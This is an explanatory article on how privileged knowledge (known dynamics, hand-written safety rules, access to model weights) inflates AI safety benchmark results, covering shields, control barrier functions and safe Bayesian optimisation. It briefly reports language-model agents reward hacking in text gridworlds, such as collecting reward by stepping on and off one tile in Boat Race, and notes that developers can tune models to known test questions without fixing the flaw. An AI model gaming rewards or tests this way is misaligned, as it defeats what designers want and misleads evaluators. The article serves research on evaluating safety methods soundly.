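# Safety methods that rely on privileged knowledge, and how they are benchmarked

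## What is privileged knowledge, and where can it enter a test?

AI safety methods aim to keep an AI system from doing harm, or to find out in advance whether it is likely to. One method might stop a robot arm before it hits a person, and another might search a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for signs of dishonest answers. Many of these methods need something besides the AI system itself, such as an accurate model of the surroundings, a safety rule that somebody has already written, or permission to look inside the AI model. Researchers in a laboratory usually have these things, but the people who would later rely on the method often don't.

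Privileged knowledge is information that a method or its test uses but that would be missing, uncertain or restricted where people intend to use the method. It causes trouble mainly in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare methods. Anyone who builds a benchmark knows things about it that nobody will know about the real setting, such as exactly what every action does and which outcomes count as unsafe. Some of that knowledge can reach the method under test, even if nobody intends it to, and the method then scores better than it would in real use.

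### Agents, environments and dynamics

Much of the research comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving feedback. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. A state describes the environment at one moment: for a robot vacuum cleaner, say, its position, its battery charge and where the furniture stands. In each state the agent takes an action, and the rule by which it picks actions is its policy. After each action it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy with the highest value of

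V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)],

where s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward function, and E is an average over everything that chance might bring.

The dynamics are the rule that says which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Where chance plays a part, the rule gives a probability, P(s′ | s, a), for each possible next state s′. Engineers more often write the dynamics as equations of motion. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, use the example of a weight on a spring with a damper:

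m·ẍ + c·ẋ + k·x = F.

Here x is the distance from rest, ẋ the speed, ẍ the acceleration and F the outside push. The constants m, c and k are the mass, the damping and the spring's stiffness. Someone who has measured these constants can calculate where the weight will go after any push, without pushing it.

Murphy notes that one can compute the best policy outright if the dynamics are known and the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. Typically the dynamics are unknown, and the agent has to learn from experience. This is a bigger problem when the goal is safety than when it is a high score in a game, because the agent has to fall down a staircase, at least in simulation, to learn that it is dangerous.

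### Weights, activations and access

Nobody can write down equations of motion for a language model, but it does have internals, namely its weights and activations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as "the mathematical parameters that allow AI models to process inputs and generate outputs". Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers the network computes between input and output, so a new question produces new activations from the same weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) does not count activations as part of the model, since they are results of a calculation.

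The usual terms for how much of this an outsider can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches each level of access to the techniques it permits.

| Access | What the evaluator can reach | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions, hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Attacks that use those probabilities |
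| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to train the model further | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, a search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

Gradients measure how the output would change if the inputs or weights changed slightly. Authors define white-box and grey-box access differently, so it helps to check what an evaluator had access to. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access, and defines grey-box access as access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals.

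Outside evaluators of the most capable models mostly have little privileged knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Evaluators also have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

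### Three kinds of privileged knowledge

Known dynamics are the most familiar kind of privileged knowledge, because ordinary chess programs have them. The rules of chess fix which position follows each move, so the program can look many moves ahead without playing any of them. Few other activities have dynamics that are known this exactly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns to plan without being given the rules. The stated hope was to extend planning to real problems "for which there exists no perfect simulator".

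A hand-written safety rule is like a pharmacy computer's list of drugs that must not be combined. The computer blocks a listed pair without having to learn from a poisoned patient, but it does nothing about a pair that nobody has listed. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) describe the same difficulty in *AI Safety Gridworlds* for a robot that has to move a box across a room. Its owner also wants it not to break the vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people. They consider writing out every such condition laborious and brittle.

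Whether a piece of information is privileged depends on who will use the method, and where. Access to a model's internals is one example. *AI Forensics* points out that after an AI incident, the typical white-box investigator is the company that owns the model, while the typical black-box investigator is a regulator or response team that arrives later. The weights are privileged knowledge for the regulator, even though the company works with them routinely. Dynamics and written rules can likewise be privileged for one user and not for another.

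### Five points of entry

Knowledge can enter a test when people build a method, when they train it, when it runs, when they tune its settings and when they score it. The history of computer Go illustrates the first three. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts that designers built hand-crafted features of the game into AlphaGo and initially trained it on human data. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither and played better. AlphaGo Zero still used the rules of Go to search ahead while it ran, and MuZero replaced those rules with a model it had learned.

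Privileged knowledge belongs in a test's scoring. Leike and colleagues built a set of grid worlds, each at most 10 by 10 cells and each posing one safety problem. In every world, the agent learns from a reward function, R, but never sees the performance function, R*, which captures what the designers actually want. In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, so the shortest route earns the most reward under R, but on that route the agent pushes the box into a position from which it can't be moved back. R* deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall.

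Leike and colleagues expected the objection that it is unfair to score an agent on a rule it never saw. They answered that such situations are likely to arise in real safety-critical work, and that some algorithms could find the right behaviour even from a faulty reward. A simpler reason is that the benchmark tests what an agent does when its visible reward leaves something out, and scoring only the visible reward could never detect that failure. Outside the benchmark, R* exists only in the wishes of the designer, who could not write it down in full, so the benchmark has to use R* only for scoring and keep it hidden from the agent.

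Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show how much a little privileged knowledge can change a score. They turned these worlds into text for language models, with prompts that gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. In the Boat Race world, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a small circuit, but it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.06, which rose to 21.96 when the researchers told it that the goal was to complete laps. They added the hint openly, to check whether the poor score came from an unclear task. They concluded that it mostly did not, since a sister model that reasons at length reached 48.42 without the hint. But if a new safety method had included the hint and its baseline had not, that one instruction would have made the method look 31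 points better.

Privileged knowledge can also enter a test through tuning, which is easier to overlook. Çağatan and Zhao also ran GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, at different levels of computing effort. Its hidden score in Boat Race was 12.66 at the default medium level and 21.2 at high. They kept the default for their main results. A researcher who had picked the level by looking at hidden scores would have reported the higher number, even though the agent never saw R*. In deployment there is no hidden score, so nobody could choose the setting that way.

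Knowledge can also affect the test without going through the method. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the questions in a black-box test can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. This doesn't require bad faith. A shield, which checks each proposed action against a model of the environment and blocks unsafe ones, will look excellent in a simulator that runs on the same model. An auditor looking for a flaw that researchers planted in a model (a "model organism") may also have a fair idea of what kind of flaw to expect.

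Benchmarks that hide the safety score from the agent can still differ in what other information they provide. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses some of the same small worlds, the agent receives coordinates and a description of how its actions work, but nothing about safety. One world contains an item worth 5 points that makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. The description includes the points but not the randomness, which the agent has to discover. Çağatan and Zhao's agents received less information, so comparing the two studies' scores directly would be misleading.

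Even a properly hidden score needs interpretation. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Çağatan and Zhao's reasoning model scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### Privileged information in the narrower sense

Machine-learning researchers use "privileged information" more narrowly, to mean extra information that is available during training but not afterwards. *PG-SFT* (2026) credits the idea to Vapnik and Izmailov. In reinforcement learning, the extra information is usually the true state of the environment, which a simulator contains but a robot in the field can only partly observe.

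*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses two common ways to use privileged information. In teacher-student learning, researchers train a teacher policy that sees the full state, then train a student to imitate it from partial observations. In an asymmetric actor-critic, the actor chooses actions from partial observations, while a second network, the critic, sees the full state and estimates how much reward is still to come. Researchers use the critic's estimates to train the actor, and deploy only the actor. Researchers have also applied this method to language models. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic information such as correct answers and marking rubrics, which the model itself cannot use.

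Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to safety in *PIGDreamer*. They let the critics and the parts that predict reward and danger use simulator states and extra sensors during training, then switched all of these parts off for deployment. They also proved that, in their framework, estimates made without the extra information tend to understate future risk.

Using the extra information this way is fair because the policy no longer has it when it is scored. Cai and colleagues state that only performance at that stage counts. They also show that the extra information does not always help, since imitating a teacher can fail to produce a near-optimal student. This makes sense if the teacher acts on things that the student cannot see. Privileged knowledge in the broader sense also includes information that a method still needs when it is in use. For example, a shield needs its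 model of the environment at every step, and a detector that reads activations needs them for every answer it checks.

### False assumptions and expensive ones

Such a requirement is not always a defect. An engineer who builds a robot arm may know its dynamics from Newton's laws and a set of measurements. How much detail is needed depends on the job. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, whereas a racing car also needs a model of the engine, tyres and suspension. They add that the standard assumption of rigid parts may fail for soft robots and for light, flexible structures.

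The model does not have to be exact either. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept a simplified model as long as its predictions cover everything relevant to safety that the real system might do. If wind can push a drone up to half a metre off course, a model that allows for a full metre is crude but sound. A model that assumes still air is unsound, and a perfect safety record in a windless simulator is little evidence that the drone would be safe outdoors. Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe methods are "not applicable" where no sound model exists.

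Other information is true but expensive to obtain. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses tasks such as molecular design, where everyone agrees on what counts as a good result but each measurement requires a heavy simulation or a laboratory experiment. A team might be able to pay for these measurements during training but not after deployment. A benchmark that provides them for free leaves out this cost. That is a smaller fault than assuming something untrue, and a buyer with enough money can fix it by paying for the measurements.

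Access to a model's weights fits neither description, because the weights are exact and the developer already has them. Whether an outside auditor may use them depends on the developer's concerns about theft and leaks. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards could probably address most of those concerns.

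## What must a method know to guarantee safety, and what do its benchmarks hand it?

A shield's designer gives it a safety rule and a model of the environment. The shield computes from these which actions could lead to harm, so it does not have to learn which ones to block. Its guarantee depends only on the rule and the model, so the agent can be any learning program, including a neural network that nobody understands.

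### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning and explained them with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The agent controls the valve and must learn to keep energy use low, which depends on the water level in a way that isn't known beforehand. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each switch to limit wear.

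The designer starts by writing this rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The first half of the rule is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100),

and the part about closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. A matching line sets the same rule for opening. The method accepts only rules whose violation would show up at a specific moment, which includes "never overflow" but excludes "fill the tank eventually".

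The abstraction comes next. It is a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the rule. Here it includes the tank's size and the ranges of inflow and outflow, but leaves out heating. Like the drone's allowance for wind, it can be crude as long as it covers everything the real tank might do.

A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the abstraction permits, such as letting in 2 litres and drawing off none, and the other player sets the valve. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. The program calculates the winning region, which is the set of states from which the other player can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. An action is allowed if it is certain to lead to a state in that region.

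For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. That limit is derived from the three-second requirement and the inflow figure. An open valve can add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, which would bring a tank at 94 litres up to 100. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

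Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. They also proved that the shield enforces the rule, but it "only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction". If the environment ever does something that the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the shield in the game, and the proof no longer guarantees safety from that point on.

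### The induction behind the guarantee

Krasowski and colleagues express the same idea for many kinds of shield with a safety function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the method has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may be 0 for a safe action, but it must never be 1 for an unsafe one.

For φ(s, a) to equal 1, every state s′ that the action might lead to has to pass two tests:

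1. s′ satisfies the safety rule.
2. In s′ there is at least one action a′ with φ(s′, a′) = 1.

The second test makes the shield plan ahead, so that the system never reaches a state where breaking a rule has become unavoidable. A car speeding towards a cliff, for example, breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but well before that it reaches a point where no action can save it.

The guarantee then follows by induction. If the agent starts in a state that has a verified action and takes it, the next state satisfies the rule, by the first test, and has a verified action of its own, by the second. The agent takes that action, and the argument repeats until the end of the episode. The proof is valid, but the tests must cover every state that the action might lead to, and only a model of the dynamics can supply that list. The shield also needs the agent's current state. Krasowski and colleagues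 point out that a provably safe autonomous system would therefore also need a verified perception system, one whose errors stay within known bounds.

A designer who has φ can use it in three ways. Suppose an agent driving a car is about to press the accelerator to 80%, and anything above 30% is unsafe.

- **Action replacement** discards the request and substitutes some verified action, which may have nothing to do with what the agent wanted. It might pick one at random or hand over to a fail-safe controller that brakes.
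- **Action projection** finds the verified action closest to the request, here 30%. Formally, it minimises dist(a, ã) over all ã with φ(s, ã) = 1.
- **Action masking** never gives the agent the option. It removes the unverified actions before the agent chooses, and if there is a fixed list of actions, it rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

These methods differ in how much the designer has to compute. Replacement needs only one safe action per state, while masking needs a large part of the safe set, or the agent has too few actions to choose from. All of them use the same φ, so an error in the model affects them all.

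### Control barrier functions

A program can't list every state of a car or a drone, whose speed and position vary continuously. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that gives each state x a safety margin, positive or zero if the state is safe and negative if it is not. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for systems that move in discrete steps. In every safe state there must be an available action u for which

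h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows when the system takes action u in state x. The condition limits how much of the margin one step may use up. If γ is 0.2 and the margin is 10, the margin must be at least 8 after one step and at least 6.4 after two. A margin that starts at zero or above can shrink towards zero but never become negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this by applying the condition k times, which gives h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏ·h(x₀).

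Finding a suitable h is harder than it looks. For a car approaching a wall, the obvious choice is the distance d to the wall, but a car that is one metre away at motorway speed has a positive distance and no way to stop. So the margin has to be what is left of the distance after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2B),

where v is the speed and B is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same formula for a train that has to halt before a given point on the track.

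| Symbol | Meaning | What the designer has to know | For the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Current state | The true value of every quantity that matters for safety | Speed and distance to the wall |
| u | Action | What the machine is physically able to do | Braking or accelerating, within limits |
| f | Dynamics | How each action changes the state | How quickly the car slows when it brakes |
| h | Safety margin | Which outcomes are unsafe, and from which states they are still avoidable | Distance left over after an emergency stop |
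| γ | Share of the margin that one step may use up | Nothing about the world, since the designer chooses it (a smaller value keeps the system further from danger) | How soon the car has to start slowing down |

The braking rate B appears in both the dynamics and h. If the designer's value for B is wrong, the filter will mispredict the car's motion and use the wrong set of safe states.

### A car and a wall

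A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall 30 m away. Its safety filter assumes that the brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second. The stopping distance is then 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, which leaves a margin of 5 m, so the filter approves.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it was already too close to the wall to stop when the filter approved. Even if it brakes at once, it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s. If it carries on until the filter steps in, 25 m from the wall, it hits at about 12 m/s, even though the filter's logic and arithmetic are correct.

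If researchers test this filter in a simulator where cars also brake at 8 m/s², they will record no crashes, however many episodes they run, whichever learning algorithm they use and however recklessly the driver behaves. This is because the simulator and the filter contain the same error. A crash would point to a different fault, such as a coding mistake, a rounding error or a filter that responds one step late. The test therefore checks the implementation, but not the assumption about braking. To test that assumption, the researchers would have to give the simulated brakes a different value from the one in the filter, or use a real car on a wet road.

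The designer could assume 5 m/s² everywhere. The filter would be sound on both roads, but on a dry road it would start braking 15 m earlier than necessary. Feng and colleagues describe this trade-off for shields in general. The usual methods need "an accurate model of every safety-relevant aspect of the system", and a cautious model can make the system too conservative. (Their own shields narrow the uncertainty while the system runs, which introduces the problems of learned models.) An exact model therefore improves two benchmark scores. The shield has no accidents, and because it is as permissive as possible, the agent earns more reward than it would with the safety margin that a real designer would add.

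### Tests in which the shield and the simulator share a model

The first shielding experiments already gave the shields the knowledge they needed. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot in two grid worlds where it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. In one of them, it also had to avoid standing on a bomb for more than two steps. They built the shields from what they call the "precise" abstraction of each world. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers from the simulator's internal state. No shielded agent broke a rule in any of these tests, which confirms that the program that generates shields works but shows little else about safety.

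The experiments are more informative about learning. In most of the tests, the shielded agents learned faster than the unshielded ones. In the larger grid world, only one version found the best route. Its agent submitted its three top-ranked actions in order, and the shield picked the first safe one. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe, and argue that this is unavoidable if what is safe depends on the state of the environment.

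Krasowski and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They used two standard control tasks: balancing an upside-down pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that can move only in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. Every provably safe method stayed safe. The ordinary agents, which had no shield, committed safety violations during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

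In the quadrotor test, the simulator pushes the drone at random at each step, with a strength between −0.1 and 0.1 in each of two directions. But the researchers computed the set of safe states for exactly that range, so the drone never faced a push outside the guarantee, such as one of 0.15. They describe the result as confirming the theory that such methods are always safe when the conditions of the proof hold. That is a fair description, so the experiment could not have tested whether those conditions hold for any real drone.

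They argue that the results should carry over to practice because engineers often control complicated machines with simplified models plus an allowance for disturbances. Engineers can check such a model against recordings of the real machine's behaviour, and if the model covers everything in the recordings, the simplified test resembles practice. I think the main limitation is that this check can only show that the model covers what was recorded, which might not include driving on a wet road.

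The benchmark does measure well how the three uses of φ compare, because all of them worked from the same set of safe states. Averaged over the five algorithms, agents with action replacement earned more reward than those with projection or masking, and their shields intervened less often. A small penalty for each intervention raised the reward further, above the average of the unshielded agents. Shielded agents also started from a higher reward and levelled off about as quickly as the others, or sooner. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to explore.

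The tests also exposed practical problems that the theory leaves out. With action projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find any safe action, so it needed a backup controller. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or something similar. Their way of checking actions also becomes too slow for systems with many state variables. Problems like these would arise even with a perfect model, so a simulator that matches the shield's model is a good place to find them.

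MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds from June 2026, generates the shield's model from the test environment itself. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, built it to go with TempestPy, a library for adding shields to ordinary reinforcement-learning code. One command exports a grid world as a formal model, from which TempestPy computes the shield. The environment and the model are therefore "aligned by construction", as Pranger and Könighofer put it, and can differ only if the export has a bug.

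Their shields work with probabilities. The risk of an action is the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and p(s′) is the lowest achievable chance of an accident from s′. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a threshold. In one world the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping in the direction in which a tile tilts. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents still fell in a small number of times. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which permits small risks. Moreover, the threshold applies to each action separately, and an agent that takes one small risk after another can exceed it over a whole episode.

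In a second world, an adversary patrols a fixed route and the agent must not get caught. The threshold was zero, and the shielded agents learned to reach the goal while persistently avoiding the adversary, whereas unshielded agents kept getting caught. The shield assumes the adversary might make any permitted move, which covers more behavior than the test contains. The guarantee would therefore still hold if the adversary changed its route, but might not if it moved two squares at a time.

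Pranger and Könighofer present these worlds as a playground for learning to use shields, and the worlds suit that purpose well. They call the construction of faithful models "a formidable challenge" and don't claim to have solved it. Their present method has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments. A researcher who reports zero violations in MiniGridSafe has shown that a shield can be computed and attached correctly, but not that anyone could have written the model without the export command.

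### Looking ahead by running the environment

Most Atari games have no written model, because their rules are embedded in old program code. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) instead uses the game's emulator, the program that imitates the original console. Before each move, the shield runs the emulator a few steps ahead with different sequences of actions to see which ones lead to an unsafe state. It then lets the agent make its preferred move among those that can still continue safely. If no move can, the agent acts as it would have without the shield.

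They wrote 43 safety properties by hand for about 30 games. Some are simple, such as not overheating the gun in Assault. Others demand almost perfect play, such as a Bowling property under which every throw that isn't a strike is unsafe. They tested seven trained agents without a shield, from 30 starting positions per game. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, including the one about the gun in Assault, and only 4 properties were satisfied by all seven.

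This first result doesn't depend on privileged knowledge in the method, because the agents were ordinary game-players and the hand-written properties were used only to assess their safety. It is good evidence that training for a high score does not reliably produce safe play, although agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69). The choice of properties still matters, and Giacobbe and Kroening call it "highly subjective", a problem for any benchmark with a written safety rule.

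The shield, by contrast, uses the game itself as its model, which is the best model possible. A self-driving car has no equivalent, because it can't try out manoeuvres in real traffic and then undo them. Looking five steps ahead, the shield fixed, for both agents tested, all the properties for which a violation can always be avoided within the last ten frames. But 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one agent, and 21 for the other, with or without the shield.

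Because the model is exact, these failures must come from not looking far enough ahead. In Bowling, a throw that misses every pin goes wrong when the player releases the ball, hundreds of frames before the miss. Looking further ahead quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. With 18 actions, there are already about 1.9 million five-step sequences, though the shield usually finds a safe one long before trying them all. To guarantee safety, a method therefore needs to know both the exact dynamics and whether safety can continue from the state where its look-ahead ends. The winning region and the barrier function provide that second piece of knowledge.

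*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares a valid safety check with an approximate one in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. When a valid filter simulated the outcome of each action before allowing it, agents had no safety violations and earned at least as much reward as the baselines. When a neural network's estimate of safety replaced that check, agents had some violations, but far fewer than the baselines.

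Researchers now apply the same kinds of filter to robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions. The arms' policies are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports tests of a look-ahead filter that had an exact simulator. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the episodes were still unsafe even with a perfect model. Further tests examined model mismatch by adding errors to the object positions that the filter reads.

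Even within one benchmark, filters can receive different information about their surroundings. SafeLIBERO places obstacles in the way of a simulated robot arm. An earlier filter for it uses an AI model to identify the obstacle the arm is most likely to hit. *VLPSA* (2026) replaces this step with the correct answer, to avoid the overhead of querying the model. That is reasonable for studying how well the filter steers around a known obstacle, but the test can't reveal collisions caused by the filter guarding against the wrong object. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), the filter has to estimate an obstacle's position and shape from images and the simulator's depth readings. In its tests with moving obstacles, the arm had touched something in 82% of the episodes flagged as unsafe without the filter, and in 48% of those flagged with it. Scores from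 these two set-ups would measure different abilities, though both carry the benchmark's name.

### Giving the controller a wrong model on purpose

A benchmark can supply a model and still test what happens when that model is wrong. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a set of simulated tasks with a pole balanced on a cart and with simple quadrotors. Each time a task restarts, the software can give the controller the equations of motion and the safety constraints in symbolic form, which a barrier function or a planning method can use directly. According to the paper, no earlier benchmark with the same standard interface could do this. This seems to be a clear case of privileged knowledge.

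However, the software can also change the simulated machine without changing the equations it gives the method. It can vary the masses and the length of the pole, add noise to the measurements, disturb the commands sent to the motors, or apply an outside force such as wind. Yuan and colleagues gave controllers a model with parameters "overestimated by 150%" in some of their own tests. A violation in such a test can come from the error in the model, so the result partly reflects how much error the method tolerates.

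One of the controllers plans ahead with the supplied model and corrects it from experience. On the cart-pole task, it started with the wrong parameters, but after learning it moved the cart almost exactly as a standard controller with the true parameters did. On a quadrotor task, the path ran outside the permitted area, so the quadrotor could not follow all of it without breaking the constraints. The learning controller kept within the constraints and gave up some accuracy on the path. A simpler planner that had the same kind of parameter error but did not learn broke the constraints more.

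In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of learning speed, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which received no model, needed around 1,000 seconds of simulated practice to match what the planning controller could do before any training. The planning controller reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less, which Yuan and colleagues attribute largely to the reasonable model it started with. An engineer who already has such a model can use this result as it stands, but for someone who would first have to build one, the comparison should include the work of building it.

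Another test changed the pole's length after the controllers were ready. Controllers with a model, even an inexact one, seemed less affected than those without. One reinforcement-learning agent had trained against an adversary that disturbed its commands. It handled that kind of noise well but did less well when the pole's length changed, which it had not trained for.

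## What happens when the model of the environment is wrong or has to be learned?

A safety filter with the wrong braking rate can let a car hit a wall, and testing it in a simulator with the same wrong rate won't reveal the fault. An engineer who distrusts the equations of motion could instead use safe Bayesian optimisation, which learns from trials without a model of the dynamics. However, its safety guarantee depends on a number that is harder to determine than a braking rate.

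Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each trial is slow or expensive. Safe Bayesian optimisation also requires that no trial score below a fixed threshold. Researchers have used it to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation, where a bad trial could wreck the robot or hurt the patient. There is therefore no practice period for adjusting the method itself.

### How SafeOpt decides what to try

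SafeOpt, a method from 2015, starts from at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. After each trial it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting x an estimated score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near settings that SafeOpt has already tried and grows with distance. From these it computes a pessimistic score,

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x),

where β controls how pessimistic it is. A new setting x′ counts as safe if there is a setting x, already in the safe set, for which

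ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here h is the threshold, d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope the score can have.

Suppose the threshold is 4, and a safe setting has an estimated score of 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The score can change by at most 4 points for each unit on the dial. If β is 2, the pessimistic score is 6, and SafeOpt may move the dial by half a unit. If β is 6, the pessimistic score is exactly 4 and the dial can't move at all. A β that is too large therefore stops the search, and one that is too small lets SafeOpt try settings that may be unsafe.

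The theory gives a valid β as the sum of two terms. SafeOpt can compute the first from the noise level, the settings tried so far and the permitted failure probability. The second is the norm of the unknown function, ‖f‖, or any guaranteed upper bound on it.

The norm measures how wildly a function varies, relative to a kernel that the user chooses. A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how closely the scores at two settings go together, typically near 1 for neighbours and near 0 for distant settings. If the function is a sum of bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ), its norm is given by

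‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ·αⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If two neighbouring settings have k = 0.9, a function built from bumps at these settings, with the value 0.5 at both, has a norm of about 0.51. If the function instead drops from 0.5 at one to −0.5 at the other, its norm is about 2.24, because the drop requires two tall bumps of opposite sign (5 and −5) that nearly cancel.

### Why users can't supply the norm

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns practical knowledge into an upper bound. Some describe the norm as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Others approximate it from the function's exact values at many points, which nobody has for an unknown function. These approximations also generally approach the norm from below,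 whereas safety needs a bound from above. An engineer may know a robot arm's weight or a motor's speed, but there is no known way to derive the norm from such facts.

A cautious user can't just pick a huge number either, because SafeOpt then gets stuck, as in the dial example. It's also hard to know what counts as huge without a sense of the norm's typical size. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had avoided the problem by fixing β at a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4. This can work well in practice, but it voids the guarantee.

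They measured the damage on 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function. The permitted failure probability was 1%. LoSBO, in the last row, is their own alternative.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
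| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With the norm set to a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate was still below 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and a user has only one function. On the worst of the 100 functions, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. Fixing β at 2 did worse, with 2,862 unsafe runs in its worst case. These worst cases are weak evidence of how often a typical user would have an unsafe run.

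SafeOpt was safe when given the true norm, but almost a third of its runs never started. Doubling the norm raised that share to two thirds. Even a user who somehow knew the true norm would lose performance in exchange for the guarantee. The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made its length scale (the distance over which scores stay similar) four times too long, some runs were unsafe again.

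### Replacing the norm or estimating it

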